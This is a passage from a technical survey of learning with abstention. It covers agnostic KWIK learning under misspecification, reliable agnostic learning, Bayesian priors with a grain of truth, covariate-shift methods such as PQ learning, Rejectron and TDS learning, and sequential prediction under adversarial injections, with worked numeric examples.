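*Agnostic KWIK learning and efficient approximate reinforcement learning* (Szita and Szepesvári, 2011) allows the true function to lie outside the hypothesis class. As Gangrade and colleagues summarise the setting, the learner knows a number Δ such that some rule in its class stays within Δ of the true function. The learner then abstains only finitely many times, but its answers may be off by slightly more than 2Δ.

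For a finite class without noise, the learner can guarantee an error of at most 2Δ whenever it answers. After each observation, it discards every rule whose prediction was off by more than Δ. The rule closest to the truth is never off by more than Δ, so it always survives. If the remaining predictions for a new input span at most 2Δ, the learner answers with their midpoint, which is within Δ of the closest rule's prediction and so within 2Δ of the truth. If they span more than 2Δ, it abstains and observes the true output. That output cannot be within Δ of both the highest and the lowest prediction, so the learner discards at least one rule. With K rules there are at most K − 1 abstentions, as in the realizable case.

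In the line example with Δ = 0.05, this method keeps every line that passes within 0.05 of both observations. Their slopes range from −19 to 1, and their predictions at x = 1 range from −18.9 to 1, so the learner abstains there. If it then observes an output of 1, the remaining lines have slopes between about 0.95 and 1, and the learner can answer everywhere between 0 and 1 with an error of at most 0.075.

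This guarantee still assumes realizability. In effect, the learner replaces each line with a band that extends 0.05 above and below it, and assumes that one of the bands contains the whole true function. If the true function deviates from the closest line by as much as 0.06, the learner may discard that line and again be confidently wrong.

A class of two rules shows that no learner can guarantee errors smaller than 2Δ in general. Suppose one rule always predicts 0, the other always predicts 2Δ, and the adversary presents new inputs whose output is Δ. Each observation is within Δ of both rules, so neither can be ruled out. The next output could be as low as −Δ or as high as 3Δ, so any answer could be off by at least 2Δ. A learner that guarantees smaller errors has to abstain on every new input.

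### How much slower learning becomes

Szita and Szepesvári found that learning with misfit can be substantially slower than in the standard framework, even for simple problems. One example is learning a straight line when inputs can be arbitrarily large. Without misfit, the learner never needs to abstain more than twice. With Δ = 0.05 and a promised accuracy of 2Δ, an adversary can present the inputs 1, 10, 100 and so on. Each output determines the slope accurately enough to predict at inputs of similar size but not at one ten times larger, so the learner never stops abstaining.

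Limiting the size of the inputs doesn't help if there are many variables. In 1,000 dimensions, one can choose over 200 million unit vectors such that the dot product of any two is between −0.2 and 0.2. Suppose the true output is 1 for one of these vectors and 0 for all the others. The linear function with that vector as its weights is then within Δ = 0.2 of the truth on all of them. The adversary presents the vectors one by one, each with an output of 0. The next output could still be 1, and no answer is within 2Δ = 0.4 of both 0 and 1. The learner therefore has to abstain more than 200 million times, compared with 1,000 times if the function is exactly linear. If the misfit is at most 0.022 instead of 0.2, the same construction allows at most 2,000 vectors.

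A related result concerns *bandit* problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses one of several options and sees only the reward of the option it chose. Du, Kakade and colleagues showed that the agent may need exponentially many trials even if a linear model approximates all the rewards to the same accuracy. *Comments on the Du-Kakade-Wang-Yang Lower Bounds* (2019) points out that their example violates the assumptions behind existing upper bounds based on the eluder dimension. The example relies on features that allow an accurate approximation but are uninformative, so it does not show that learning from an approximate model is always impractical.

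The designer also has to know how large the misfit can be. *Dealing With Misspecification In Fixed-Confidence Linear Top-m Identification* (2021) considers a learner that must find the m best options from noisy samples of their rewards. If the linear model is wrong and the learner is given no upper limit on the deviation, it can do no better than a learner that assumes no structure. A known limit also stops helping once it is large enough, which is always the case when it reaches the difference between the highest and lowest average rewards. *Identifying All ε-Best Arms in (Misspecified) Linear Bandits* (2025) reaches the same conclusion for a similar task and shows how to modify an algorithm when the limit is known.

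Some algorithms can run without being given the misfit, although their guarantees still depend on it. One is the method in *Efficient Active Learning with Abstention* (2022), whose error bound holds only if the misfit is no larger than the accuracy the designer wants. A designer who can't estimate the misfit can therefore run the method but can't tell whether the bound applies.

### Acting on an approximate model

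Szita and Szepesvári also proved that an efficient agnostic KWIK learner still gives an efficient reinforcement-learning algorithm. However, to lose at most ε of value, an agent needs transition probabilities accurate to about ε(1 − γ)² (see the previous section). If their errors can be as large as 2Δ, the agent may lose on the order of 2Δ/(1 − γ)². With γ = 0.99 and a maximum value of 100, the loss can be about 2 when Δ = 0.0001 and about 20 when Δ = 0.001. When Δ = 0.005, the bound on the loss reaches the maximum value, so it guarantees nothing.

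Designers can instead stop requiring every answer to be accurate. *Online Learning with Abstention* observes that KWIK learning amounts to setting an infinite penalty for an error and a finite penalty for an abstention, provided the learner sees every label. If every rule in the class makes errors, an infinite penalty makes them all equally bad. With a finite penalty for errors, a learner can aim for low regret, which makes sense whether or not any rule is perfect.

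*Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* uses low-regret learners in this way. Its method finds a nearly optimal policy even if the real system is outside the class, as long as some model in the class has low training error and the designer can supply experience that covers the situations a good policy would meet (a good exploration distribution). The method doesn't abstain, so the designer has to know in advance where the agent needs data.

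Low regret may not be enough when an agent uses a learner's predictions to choose its actions. In *Large-Scale Bandit Problems and KWIK Learning*, Abernethy, Amin and colleagues (2013) studied bandit problems with a huge number of situations and options, such as choosing advertisements for search queries. Their agent searches for the best option using a KWIK learner's predictions. If the learner abstains on an option, the agent stops searching, tries that option and passes the result to the learner. Each abstention therefore causes at most one bad round, and the average regret over T rounds is at most B/T + ε + δ, where B is the KWIK bound. They also proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that no general method can do the same efficiently with a learner that only has low regret. The stricter KWIK guarantee is valuable to an agent, but it requires a hypothesis class that contains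 the true rule or is a known distance from it.

### Noise and misfit in a fixed training set

Noisy labels can empty the version space even when the best possible rule is in the class. *Agnostic* methods, which allow for noise and misfit, therefore keep every rule whose training error is close to the lowest. Suppose there are K rules and m independent examples. With probability at least 1 − δ, each rule's training error is within

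σ = √(ln(2K/δ)/(2m))

of its true error rate. The best rule in the class then has a training error at most 2σ above the lowest. A learner that keeps all rules up to this limit will keep the best one, so whenever the rules it has kept are unanimous, their answer is also the best rule's answer. For 1,000 rules, 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the limit is 4.6 percentage points above the lowest training error.

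Wiener and El-Yaniv extended the consistent selective strategy along these lines in 2011 and 2015. *The Extended Littlestone's Dimension for Learning with Mistakes and Abstentions* describes the resulting predictor as having zero error relative to the best hypothesis in the class. The earlier test with two fits also applies here. The learner finds the rule with the lowest training error, then the lowest error among rules that give the new input the opposite label, and abstains if the two errors differ by at most 2σ. For linear classifiers, this test is much harder to compute than a check for perfect separation.

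Noise also reduces coverage. If 10% of labels are flipped at random and the class contains 1,000 evenly spaced thresholds, the argument above shows that the learner abstains on at most about 23% of inputs after 10,000 examples. Without noise, the average abstention rate would be at most 0.02%. A finer analysis that compares rules on the inputs where they differ can lower the 23% bound.

Matching the best rule in the class may be the most a learner can do when noise is the only problem, but if the class doesn't contain the true rule, its best rule can be systematically wrong. Suppose inputs are uniform between 0 and 1 and the true label is 1 only between 0.5 and 0.9. The best threshold is 0.5, which gets the top tenth of inputs wrong. With 10,000 examples, every threshold the learner keeps lies between about 0.4 and 0.6. All of these thresholds label inputs above 0.9 as 1, so the learner answers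 there and is wrong every time. Because it abstains only on inputs that the best threshold classifies correctly, its selective risk is slightly higher than that threshold's 10% error rate.

*Reliable agnostic learning* (Kalai, Kanade and Mansour, 2009) makes a different comparison. To avoid false positives, the learner considers only rules that never answer 1 wrongly and looks for the one with the fewest false negatives. It can also find a rule that never answers 0 wrongly, then answer only where the two rules agree. In the example, the only threshold without false positives is 1, which labels essentially every input 0. The best threshold without false negatives is 0.5. The two rules agree below 0.5 and disagree above it, so the combined learner answers half the inputs and makes no errors.

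The learner has to estimate from examples which rules are free of false positives, and it can discard any rule that produces one in training. By the PAC argument, the rules that remain after enough examples probably all have a low false-positive rate. This doesn't require the true rule to be in the hypothesis class, but the guarantee again only bounds the error rate on inputs from the same source as the training examples.

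Label noise affects reliable learning much more than it affects learning with a set of low-error rules. If every input has a 10% chance of a flipped label, every rule that ever answers 1 has false positives, so the reliable learner ends up abstaining on everything. A set of low-error rules still works well under noise, but it repeats the best rule's systematic errors, which reliable learning avoids. A designer choosing between them therefore needs some idea of whether no rule fits because of noise or because of systematic errors.

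The guarantee for Gangrade and colleagues' online learner also compares it with a rule that makes no errors. The learner's class includes a rule that always abstains, so an error-free rule always exists. Where no rule represents the truth well, their learner is meant to keep abstaining, whereas an agnostic KWIK learner eventually gives an answer that may be off by 2Δ. But if only the rule that always abstains is free of errors, the guarantee doesn't limit how often the learner abstains.

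When the true rule differs from the class on at most l inputs, the learner has to be allowed at least l mistakes, as an earlier section explained. For infinite classes, Zhang and Chaudhuri showed that even this may not be enough. Some classes with Littlestone dimension d require l + d mistakes before any limit on abstentions is possible. With k ≥ l + d mistakes, the total of mistakes and abstentions is at most

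(k + 1) · e^((2k+2)/(k+1−l−d))

For d = 3 and l = 2, this is about 977,000 with five mistakes and 430 with ten.

### A prior with a grain of truth

A Bayesian learner gives each rule a prior probability and updates it as labels arrive. In MIRI's talk, Taylor supposes that the system's prior Q is wrong and that the rule really comes from an unknown distribution P. The system should do almost as well, on average over P, as if it knew P. To make this feasible, she adds a *grain of truth* condition, which is that for some number k and every rule f,

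Q(f) ≥ P(f)/k

This means that Q is a mixture that gives P a weight of 1/k. If a failure has probability q when the rule comes from Q, it has probability at most kq when the rule comes from P. For k = 100, a designer who wants at most a 1% chance of a serious error has to build a system that, under its own prior, has at most a 0.01% chance of making one. Taylor said the work was incomplete, but that initial results suggested a system could do well and avoid catastrophic behaviour in at least some cases, such as online supervised learning.

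The condition lets the prior's weights be wrong by a factor of k, but if the prior Q gives a rule zero probability, P must too. So in the opening example, a prior over straight lines fails the condition for every k.

A related argument applies to a single true hypothesis with prior probability w. Bad luck can lower its posterior probability, but the chance that it ever falls below δw is at most δ, even if an adversary picks the inputs. An agent that keeps every hypothesis whose posterior probability is at least δw therefore keeps the true one for the whole run with probability at least 1 − δ. It can then restrict itself to actions that all the retained hypotheses support.

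In 2021, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda applied this kind of caution to imitation, with an agent that defers to the person it imitates when likely hypotheses disagree. Suppose that under one hypothesis a driver brakes with probability 0.9 and swerves with probability 0.1, while under another each action has probability 0.5. The agent can take each action with its lowest probability under any retained hypothesis, so it brakes with probability 0.5, swerves with probability 0.1 and defers with the remaining 0.4. If the true hypothesis is among those retained, the agent is never more likely than the driver to take any given action.

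In 2024, Bengio and colleagues proposed bounds on the probability that an action causes harm. An agent can get a cautious bound by taking the highest probability of harm under any hypothesis it has retained. If the probabilities under three hypotheses are 0.1%, 0.5% and 4%, the bound is 4%. An agent with a limit of 1% then refuses the action, even if the 4% hypothesis is so unlikely that the weighted average is well below 1%.

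These arguments require the true hypothesis to have some prior probability, and a good approximation may not be a safe substitute. Suppose the true hypothesis is missing, hypothesis A predicts everyday events slightly better than hypothesis B, and only B predicts a rare danger. If the log-probability A assigns to each observation is higher than B's by 0.001 on average, 10,000 observations shift the odds in A's favour by a factor of about 22,000. B may drop out of the retained set before the danger occurs, and the bound on harm then does not account for that danger.

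### Adding more rules to the class

A designer could try to make realizability plausible by including as many rules as possible. The forum post *reliable prediction* describes a powerful but not especially reliable system that predicts how people would answer yes-or-no questions. The system should answer only where its predictions are reliable and collect training data elsewhere. It would seem to need a large class of rules, since a short list is unlikely to contain the one behind people's answers.

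Expanding the class to include every possible function restores the guarantee but makes it useless. Both labels remain possible for every input the learner hasn't seen, so it can only memorise. For a finite class, the bound on abstentions depends on the number of hypotheses. *Concentration and Confidence for Discrete Bayesian Sequence Predictors* (2013) gives a Bayesian KWIK learner for K hypotheses about a sequence of symbols, with the same bound as for K meteorologists, on the order of (K/ε²) ln(K/δ) abstentions. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, that is about a million abstentions for 1,000 hypotheses and 1.7 billion for a million. If the hypotheses are all computer programs up to some length, each extra bit of length roughly doubles K, and therefore the bound.

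If the true hypothesis is simple, a prior that favours simple hypotheses can help keep the class small. At most 1/w hypotheses can have a prior probability of w or more, so a learner that considers only those has a class of at most 1/w hypotheses. But it has to choose w without knowing the true hypothesis's prior probability, and if w is too high, the class again excludes the true hypothesis.

In 2013, Abernethy and colleagues described noisy linear regression as the richest problem with a known KWIK algorithm. They also mentioned functions that can change only gradually, for which the learner needs no list of formulas. Suppose each input consists of n numbers between 0 and 1, and the output changes by no more than the largest change in any of these numbers. Without noise, a learner with a tolerance of 0.1 can repeat the output of any stored input that differs from the new one by at most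 0.1 in every number, and abstain if there is none. This works for the wobbling line in the opening example if the wobbles are gentle enough. The learner abstains at most 10ⁿ times, which is ten times for one variable and ten billion for ten variables.

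## Abstaining when the test data differ from the training data

A learner whose hypothesis class contains the true rule can still fail if its inputs change after training. Under *covariate shift*, the inputs come from a new distribution while the rule that labels them stays the same. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of software trained on lung scans from before 2019, which may miss abnormalities due to COVID-19 because its training set contained none.

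Selective risk is an average over one distribution, so a bound on it does not by itself guarantee anything about another. In the earlier example of 90 common and ten unusual animals, a system that answers whenever three of the four cat rules agree has a selective risk of 4.3%, because only four of its 94 answers are about dachshunds. If half of the pictures are dachshunds and the rest are common animals, half of its answers are wrong. Thresholds set on held-out data and the uncertainty estimates of neural networks can fail similarly, as later sections explain.

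If no kind of input becomes more than M times as common in the test data as in the training data, the error rate grows at most M-fold, so the bound from training still limits it. Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples* (OOD: out of distribution), call this a common assumption and note that it makes abstention unnecessary. The assumption fails for COVID-19 scans, which had never appeared before and then became common.

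The consistent selective strategy predicts only when all the rules in the class that fit the training data agree, so it makes no errors under any covariate shift, as long as the true rule is in the class. But it may abstain on every new input even without a shift, as it does for singletons and for straight lines with inputs on two arcs. A useful guarantee for such classes therefore has to permit some errors.

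### Few errors on the new data, few rejections on the old

Goldwasser and colleagues call the distribution of training inputs P and that of test inputs Q. A *PQ learner* receives labelled examples from P and unlabelled inputs from Q. It returns a classifier and a *selector*, which decides which inputs the classifier answers. With high probability, the pair must meet two limits for every P, every Q and every true rule in the class:

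- The classifier answers wrongly on at most a share ε of inputs from Q.
- The selector rejects at most a share ε of inputs from P.

No learner can be guaranteed to answer most inputs from Q, because Q may have nothing in common with the training data. But the rejection rate on Q is at most the rejection rate on P plus the *total variation distance* between P and Q, which is the smallest share of inputs from P that must be replaced to obtain Q. If 10% of scans now show a new disease and the rest are as before, the selector rejects at most 10% + ε of all scans.

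The error limit ε applies to wrong answers as a share of all test inputs, including the rejected ones. If ε is 1% and the learner answers only 5% of the test inputs, its selective risk can be as high as 20%.

### Why the learner needs the test inputs as a batch

Suppose each rule labels one interval of the line positive and everything else negative, and all 1,000 training examples are negative. The positive interval could lie in any of the 1,001 gaps between and around them. If the learner has to choose its selector before seeing the test inputs, any gap it answers in might contain the positive interval, and Q might put every test input in that interval. If it rejects all the gaps, it rejects nearly everything from P.

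With 1,000 unlabelled test inputs, the learner can reject every gap that contains more than 30 of them and answer "negative" elsewhere. The positive interval lies inside a single gap, so at most 30 answers are wrong, or 3% of the batch. The learner rejects at most 32 gaps, and for a continuous P even the 32 largest gaps have a combined probability of only about 14% on average. With 10,000 training examples, 10,000 test inputs and a limit of 300 inputs per gap, errors are still at most 3% of the batch, and the learner rejects at most about 2% of P on average.

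Batches also help against an attacker who finds one image that a classifier gets wrong and submits it repeatedly. Each copy may look normal alone, but a dense cluster of them is suspicious. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that a service that must classify images immediately could still check for such clusters once a day. The next section covers Edelman and Goel's work on the online version, where the learner must decide about each input as it arrives.

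### The Rejectron algorithm

Goldwasser and colleagues' algorithm, Rejectron, works for any class of finite VC dimension:

1. Train an ordinary classifier h that fits all n training labels.
2. Among the rules that agree with h on every training input, find the one that differs from h on the most test inputs not yet rejected.
3. If it differs on more than a share ε of the test batch, reject every input on which it differs from h, including future ones, and return to step 2.
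4. Otherwise stop, and answer with h on all other inputs.

Suppose h is cat rule D, ε is 5%, and the batch is the 100 pictures with six lions and four dachshunds. D labels both kinds of animal "cat". Rules B and C differ from it on the lions, so Rejectron rejects the lions. Only rule A differs on the dachshunds, which make up 4% of the batch, so Rejectron stops and answers "cat" for them. If A is the true rule, these four answers are wrong but within the limit. With 40 dachshunds in the batch, Rejectron would have rejected them too.

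The error limit holds because the true rule is always one of the candidates in step 2. If the unrejected inputs that h gets wrong made up more than a share ε of the batch, the true rule would differ from h on all of them, and Rejectron could not have stopped.

Each round rejects more than a fraction ε of the batch, so there are fewer than 1/ε rounds. The rejected region is therefore defined by few rules, and it contains none of the n training inputs because Rejectron never rejects one. Such a region probably has a low probability under P, on the order of d/(nε) for VC dimension d, ignoring logarithmic factors, and this bounds the rejections. A smaller ε therefore means fewer errors but more rejections, and the two balance when ε is about √(d/n).

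For d = 10 and 100,000 inputs of each kind, the theorem guarantees with 95% probability that at most 20% of test inputs get wrong answers and that the selector rejects at most 10% of inputs from P. With ten million of each, these limits fall to 2.3% and 1.2%. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that for some classes no learner can do better than order √(d/n), even with unlimited test inputs. Without a shift, an ordinary learner's error is of order d/n. For d = 10 and n = 100,000, √(d/n) is 1% and d/n is 0.01%.

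A similar guarantee holds against an adversary who knows the training data, the classifier and the algorithm, and who replaces any number of test inputs before the learner chooses its selector. Goldwasser and colleagues also tested a variant, URejectron, that chooses its selector without using labels. They trained a classifier on handwritten lower-case letters. In one test they included many copies of inputs that it misclassified, and in another they mixed in capital letters. They report that accuracy was high and that URejectron rejected mostly the repeated inputs or the capitals. They describe these small, controlled experiments as a proof of concept.

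### A fixed price per abstention

Kalai and Kanade replaced the two limits with Chow's losses, 1 for an error and a fixed α for an abstention. Their learner also sees the test batch before predicting. It trains a classifier h and calculates, for each way of abstaining, the highest total loss it could incur if the true rule were any of those in the version space. It then abstains in the way that minimizes this worst-case loss.

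With rule D as the classifier and α = 0.1, this learner abstains on all ten unusual animals in the batch above, for a total loss of 1. Classifying the dachshunds would reduce that loss by 0.4 but risk four errors.

For n training and n test inputs, the average loss per test input is at most

α · TV(P, Q) + 2d log₂(3n)/n

where TV is the total variation distance. With α = 0.1, a distance of 10%, d = 10 and n = 100,000, the bound is 1.4%. The first term is what a learner would pay if it knew exactly which inputs had changed and abstained on those. Kalai and Kanade avoid the √(d/n) of PQ learning because they minimise the loss on the test batch directly, without a separate limit on rejections from P. However, the bound holds only for the expected loss.

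### What makes PQ learning hard to compute

In step 2, Rejectron can use an ordinary training program. It gives the program n + 1 copies of each training input with h's label, and one copy of each remaining test input with the opposite label. Usually no rule fits all of these labels, so the program has to find the rule with the fewest errors, which is NP-hard for many simple classes of rules.

Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift*, showed that a weaker tool is enough: reliable learning, described in the previous section, which avoids false positives. Their algorithm, Slice-and-Dice, first splits the inputs by the label the classifier gives them. In each part, it trains further classifiers to flag test inputs but almost no training inputs, and rejects whatever they flag.

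A four-point example shows why the learner needs to split the points by predicted label. Suppose every rule is a line through the origin, the training inputs are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and the test batch also contains (0, 1) and (0, −1). The training labels don't determine the labels of the two new points, so the learner should reject them. No line through the origin separates both new points from both training points. But the classifier labels one training point and one new point positive, and a line through the origin can separate those two.

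Kalai and Kanade also proved the converse, that any PQ learner can serve as a reliable learner. PQ learning is therefore feasible for parities but probably not for conjunctions, even though conjunctions are easy to learn without a shift. An efficient PQ learner for conjunctions would give an efficient PAC learner for *DNF formulas*, which combine several conjunctions with "or". Finding such a PAC learner is a longstanding open problem.

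### Refusing the whole test set

*Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2023) defines *TDS learning*, in which the learner accepts or refuses the test set as a whole. If it accepts, its classifier must have an error rate of at most ε on the test distribution Q. If Q equals the training distribution P, the learner must accept with high probability. A hospital could use TDS learning to decide whether to switch on a diagnostic model at all.

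Testing directly whether Q equals P would take a number of samples exponential in the number of measurements N. Klivans and colleagues instead compare the averages of each measurement, each product of two measurements, and so on up to some order. The learner refuses if any average differs noticeably from its value under P. Otherwise it fits a polynomial to the training labels and answers with the polynomial's sign.

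This works if every rule in the class lies between two low-degree polynomials whose average squared difference under P is small. The squared difference is also a polynomial, so if the averages match, its average over the test inputs is small too. The polynomial that fits the training labels then also fits the test labels.

For linear separators, a method based on the disagreement region can be faster. The learner estimates the boundary very precisely, then checks how many test inputs fall where nearby boundaries disagree. This takes polynomial time when the boundary passes through the origin and the training inputs are Gaussian, but it fails when the boundary is far from the origin. For example, in 100 dimensions, a rule might label an input positive only if it lies at least 10 units out in one unknown direction. Gaussian training data will practically never contain a positive, so the learner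 can't infer the direction. Yet almost half of all inputs are at least 10 units from the origin, and for each of them, some rule consistent with the training data labels it positive. Klivans and colleagues answer "negative" everywhere in such cases and use the averages to check that few test inputs could lie that far out in any single direction. Their combined algorithm takes time N^O(log 1/ε).

Such run times can still be impractical, since a polynomial of degree 10 in 100 measurements has about 47 trillion coefficients. For some classes, no fast method exists. For example, an ordinary learner can learn convex sets from Gaussian inputs in roughly 2^√N steps, but any TDS learner needs a number of steps exponential in N. With 100 measurements, ignoring constants, that is 2¹⁰ steps compared with 2¹⁰⁰.

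*Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (Goel, Shetty and colleagues, 2024) points out that earlier TDS algorithms could refuse a whole test batch even when its distance from P was far below ε. The paper gives a version that tolerates a distance of the order of ε. It also gives the first efficient PQ learners for several classes when the training inputs are Gaussian or uniform random bits. These learners can reject individual inputs instead of the whole batch. The algorithm checks whether some polynomial has a much larger average square on the test batch than under P. If one does, most test inputs where that polynomial is very large must be outliers, so the algorithm rejects that region and repeats the check.

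### Results from 2026

*Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues, 2026) refines this filter by checking the inputs that the classifier labels positive separately from those it labels negative. This lets the filter use a weaker kind of polynomial approximation, which exists at low degree for many more classes. The table gives run times for PQ learning with constant error and rejection rates.

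| Class | Training inputs | Earlier run time | Run time in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNF formulas of size s | uniform bits | about N^√s | N^O(log² s) |
| Signs of quadratic polynomials | uniform bits | 2^O(N) | polynomial in N |
| Combinations of a fixed number of linear separators | log-concave (e.g. Gaussian) | no algorithm | polynomial in N |

All of these results assume a particular kind of training distribution. Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026) proved in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* that some such assumption is necessary. Researchers already knew how to build a TDS learner from a PQ learner. The 2026 paper builds a PQ learner from a TDS learner, for algorithms that work with every training distribution.

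A TDS learner examines m test inputs. If it accepts, its classifier meets the PQ limits without rejecting any inputs. If it often refuses, its refusals can be used to distinguish a batch from Q from a batch from P. Suppose it refuses 2% of batches from Q and 1% of batches from P, with m = 1,000. If we replace the inputs of a P batch with inputs from Q one at a time, the 1,000 replacements together raise the refusal rate by one percentage point, so at least one of them raises it by 0.001 points or more. That replacement gives a very weak test for whether a single input came from P or Q.

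The algorithm uses many such tests to divide the inputs into regions, and runs the TDS learner again inside each. It stops dividing a region when the TDS learner accepts there or when nearly all of the region's inputs come from either P or Q alone. It rejects inputs in regions that are nearly all Q. In regions that are nearly all P, it can give any answer, because test inputs rarely fall there.

The number of rounds grows with m², so the proof is mainly useful for showing that problems are hard. Since PQ learning of linear separators is hard without assumptions about P, TDS learning of them is too, even if every input lies at least some minimum distance from the boundary. However, Klivans and colleagues also showed that a learner can PQ-learn linear separators efficiently for every P and Q if it may ask for the labels of inputs it chooses before it sees the test set. It estimates the boundary,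 answers only for inputs far enough from it, rescales the remaining data so that more of them lie far from the boundary, and repeats.

### When the labels change or no rule fits

Neither kind of learner can detect a change in the labelling rule, because the test inputs come without labels. Suppose inputs are uniform between 0 and 1 and the true threshold moves from 0.5 to 0.6 after training. P and Q are identical, so a TDS learner must accept the test data and a PQ learner must answer on nearly every input, and both get about 10% of inputs wrong. Goldwasser and colleagues consider it reasonable to assume a fixed rule when detecting illegal images if the law depends only on the image, but they note that the law may change.

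PQ learning is also sensitive to small mismatches between the class and the labels. Suppose ten regions each contain 1% of the training inputs, all labelled negative, and 10% of the test inputs. Each rule in the class labels one region positive, and the true test labels follow one of these rules. That rule is wrong on only 1% of the training inputs and on none of the test inputs, but the learner can't tell from the training data which region is positive. It can reject all ten regions, which contain 10% of the training inputs, or answer "negative" in all of them and get 10% of the test inputs wrong. In general, Goldwasser and colleagues showed that if the best rule has an error rate of η on both distributions, no learner can guarantee errors and rejections below the order of √η.

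The bound from Chandrasekaran and colleagues weakens quickly as the best rule's error rate rises. If the best rule is wrong on 0.1% of inputs from each distribution and the learner may reject 5% of P, wrong answers make up at most 4.1% of test inputs, plus ε. If the best rule is wrong on 1%, the limit rises to 41%, plus ε.

Even where the guarantee holds, most of the rejected examples may come from one group of people. Goldwasser and colleagues mention commercial systems that classified gender from photographs and were highly inaccurate on dark-skinned faces, probably because their training sets contained mostly light-skinned ones. A PQ learner might reject many of the dark-skinned faces instead of misclassifying them. Goldwasser and colleagues advise against using PQ learning in such cases and recommend collecting more diverse training data, even if it costs more.

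## Abstaining in a data stream mixed with adversarial inputs

A PQ learner has to see a batch of test inputs first, which is impossible for a service that must respond to each input as it arrives. Goel, Hanneke and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention*, proposed a model for this situation, the *adversarial injection model*. At the start, an adversary picks a "clean" distribution of inputs and a true rule from a known class. Each of the T rounds then goes as follows:

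1. The adversary either injects an input of its choice or lets nature draw one from the clean distribution. It has to decide before it sees the draw.
2. The learner answers or abstains, without knowing where the input came from.
3. The learner sees the label, which is correct even for an injected input.

The adversary may inject any number of inputs. Every wrong answer counts as a mistake, but an abstention counts against the learner only if the input was clean, and is then called a *false abstention*. The learner is never told which inputs were clean, so it can't count its false abstentions.

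Goel and colleagues have in mind cases such as a doctor who sees symptoms outside their expertise and should decline to diagnose. *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections*, a preprint from later in 2026, gives an example in which abstaining on injected inputs really does carry no penalty. A processor can guess which way a program will branch and start work early. A wrong guess wastes work, and waiting gives up the head start. On inputs from an attacker, the designer only wants the processor to be no slower than one that never guesses, so waiting on those inputs carries no penalty. If every abstention were penalized, the adversary could raise the total penalty without limit by injecting difficult inputs.

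### Escaping the Littlestone barrier

On thresholds, an adversary that chooses every input can force endless mistakes or abstentions. In the injection model, forcing abstentions does not help the adversary. The consistent selective strategy still makes no mistakes, and the i-th clean input falls into the gap around the true threshold with probability at most 2/i, the same bound as without an adversary. Injected inputs have correct labels, so they can only narrow the gap. Over a million clean rounds, the expected number of false abstentions is at most about 28. The adversary can choose when the clean inputs arrive, but the bound depends only on their values, which the adversary cannot choose.

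This strategy still fails for classes with an infinite star number. Suppose the positive inputs form up to k separate intervals on a line. A tiny interval could lie between any two negatives, so the strategy abstains on every new input there. Goel and colleagues describe a learner that instead predicts the label of the nearest earlier inputs on either side if they agree, and abstains if they differ. Each mistake reveals either a new interval or a gap between two intervals that the learner had treated as one, so it makes at most k mistakes. The expected number of false abstentions is on the order of k ln T.

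### When the learner knows the clean distribution

Reducing an infinite class to a finite list of rules may fail when an adversary injects inputs. A learner that knows the clean distribution could try to choose the list so that some rule on it agrees with the true one on nearly all clean inputs, then follow the majority and never abstain. That rule may still be wrong on injected inputs, so the first few injections could eliminate it.

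Goel and colleagues use the distribution differently, to measure how much remains undecided. The *shattering probability* ρₖ(V) is the probability that the rules in V can label k independent clean draws in every possible way. For k = 1, this is the probability that a clean draw falls in the disagreement region, and for k above the VC dimension d, it is zero.

Suppose the class is single intervals, clean inputs are uniform between 0 and 1, and the learner has seen negatives at 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 0.99. Any new input could still have either label, so ρ₁ is 1. But two inputs can both be positive only if they lie in the same gap, so ρ₂ is only 1%. Now an input arrives in the middle of a gap. If it is negative, ρ₂ falls only to 0.995%. If it is positive, the whole interval must lie in that gap, and ρ₂ falls to 0.005%. The learner can therefore risk answering "negative", because a mistake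 would nearly locate the interval.

The 2023 learner applies this idea one level at a time, starting with k = d. For each new input, it calculates what ρₖ would become under each label. If both values are at least 60% of the current one, it abstains. Otherwise it answers with the label that gives the larger value, so every mistake reduces ρₖ by at least 40%. Once ρₖ is below T^(−k), the learner moves down to level k − 1. After the last level, it answers only where all remaining rules agree.

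The learner makes at most about 2k ln T mistakes at level k, so the total across levels is on the order of d² ln T. False abstentions are rare because a clean input seldom leaves ρₖ large under both labels. Suppose the rules can label k draws in every way whichever label the new input has. Then they can label all k + 1 inputs in every way, which the learner has already made very unlikely at level k + 1. The expected number of false abstentions is at most 6d. For d = 10 and a million rounds, the bounds are about 1,500 mistakes and 60 expected false abstentions.

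The factor d² arises because the learner starts a new count of mistakes at every level. *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs* combines the levels into a single *potential*,

Θ(V) = 1 + βρ₁(V) + β²ρ₂(V) + … + β^d ρ_d(V)

where the designer chooses β. The learner abstains if both labels would leave more than three quarters of the potential, and otherwise answers with the label that leaves more. In the interval example with β = 1,000, the potential is 11,001. The label "negative" would leave 10,951 and "positive" only 61, so the learner answers "negative".

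The potential starts at (1 + β)^d or less and never falls below 1, because the true rule always remains. Each mistake leaves at most three quarters of it. The number of mistakes is therefore at most

d · ln(1 + β) / ln(4/3)

The bound on false abstentions comes from adding the potentials that the two labels would leave. The sum can exceed Θ only because of groups of draws that the rules can label in every way, whichever label the new input gets. Adding the new input to such a group gives a larger group that the rules can also label in every way, with β times the weight. For a clean input, the excess is therefore at most Θ/β on average. The learner abstains only if the excess is above Θ/2, so it abstains on a clean input with probability at most 2/β. Over the whole run, the expected number of false abstentions is at most 2T/β.

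For d = 10 and T = β = 1,000,000, the bounds are 480 mistakes and two false abstentions. Raising β to 100 million increases the mistake bound to 640 and lowers the false abstention bound to 0.02, so the learner will probably make no false abstentions. Both bounds hold even against an adaptive adversary, and the mistake bound holds in every run.

However, the learner needs accurate values for extremely small probabilities. Edelman and Goel note that the obvious way to estimate those used by the 2023 learner would take T^O(d) clean samples.

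### What it costs not to know the distribution

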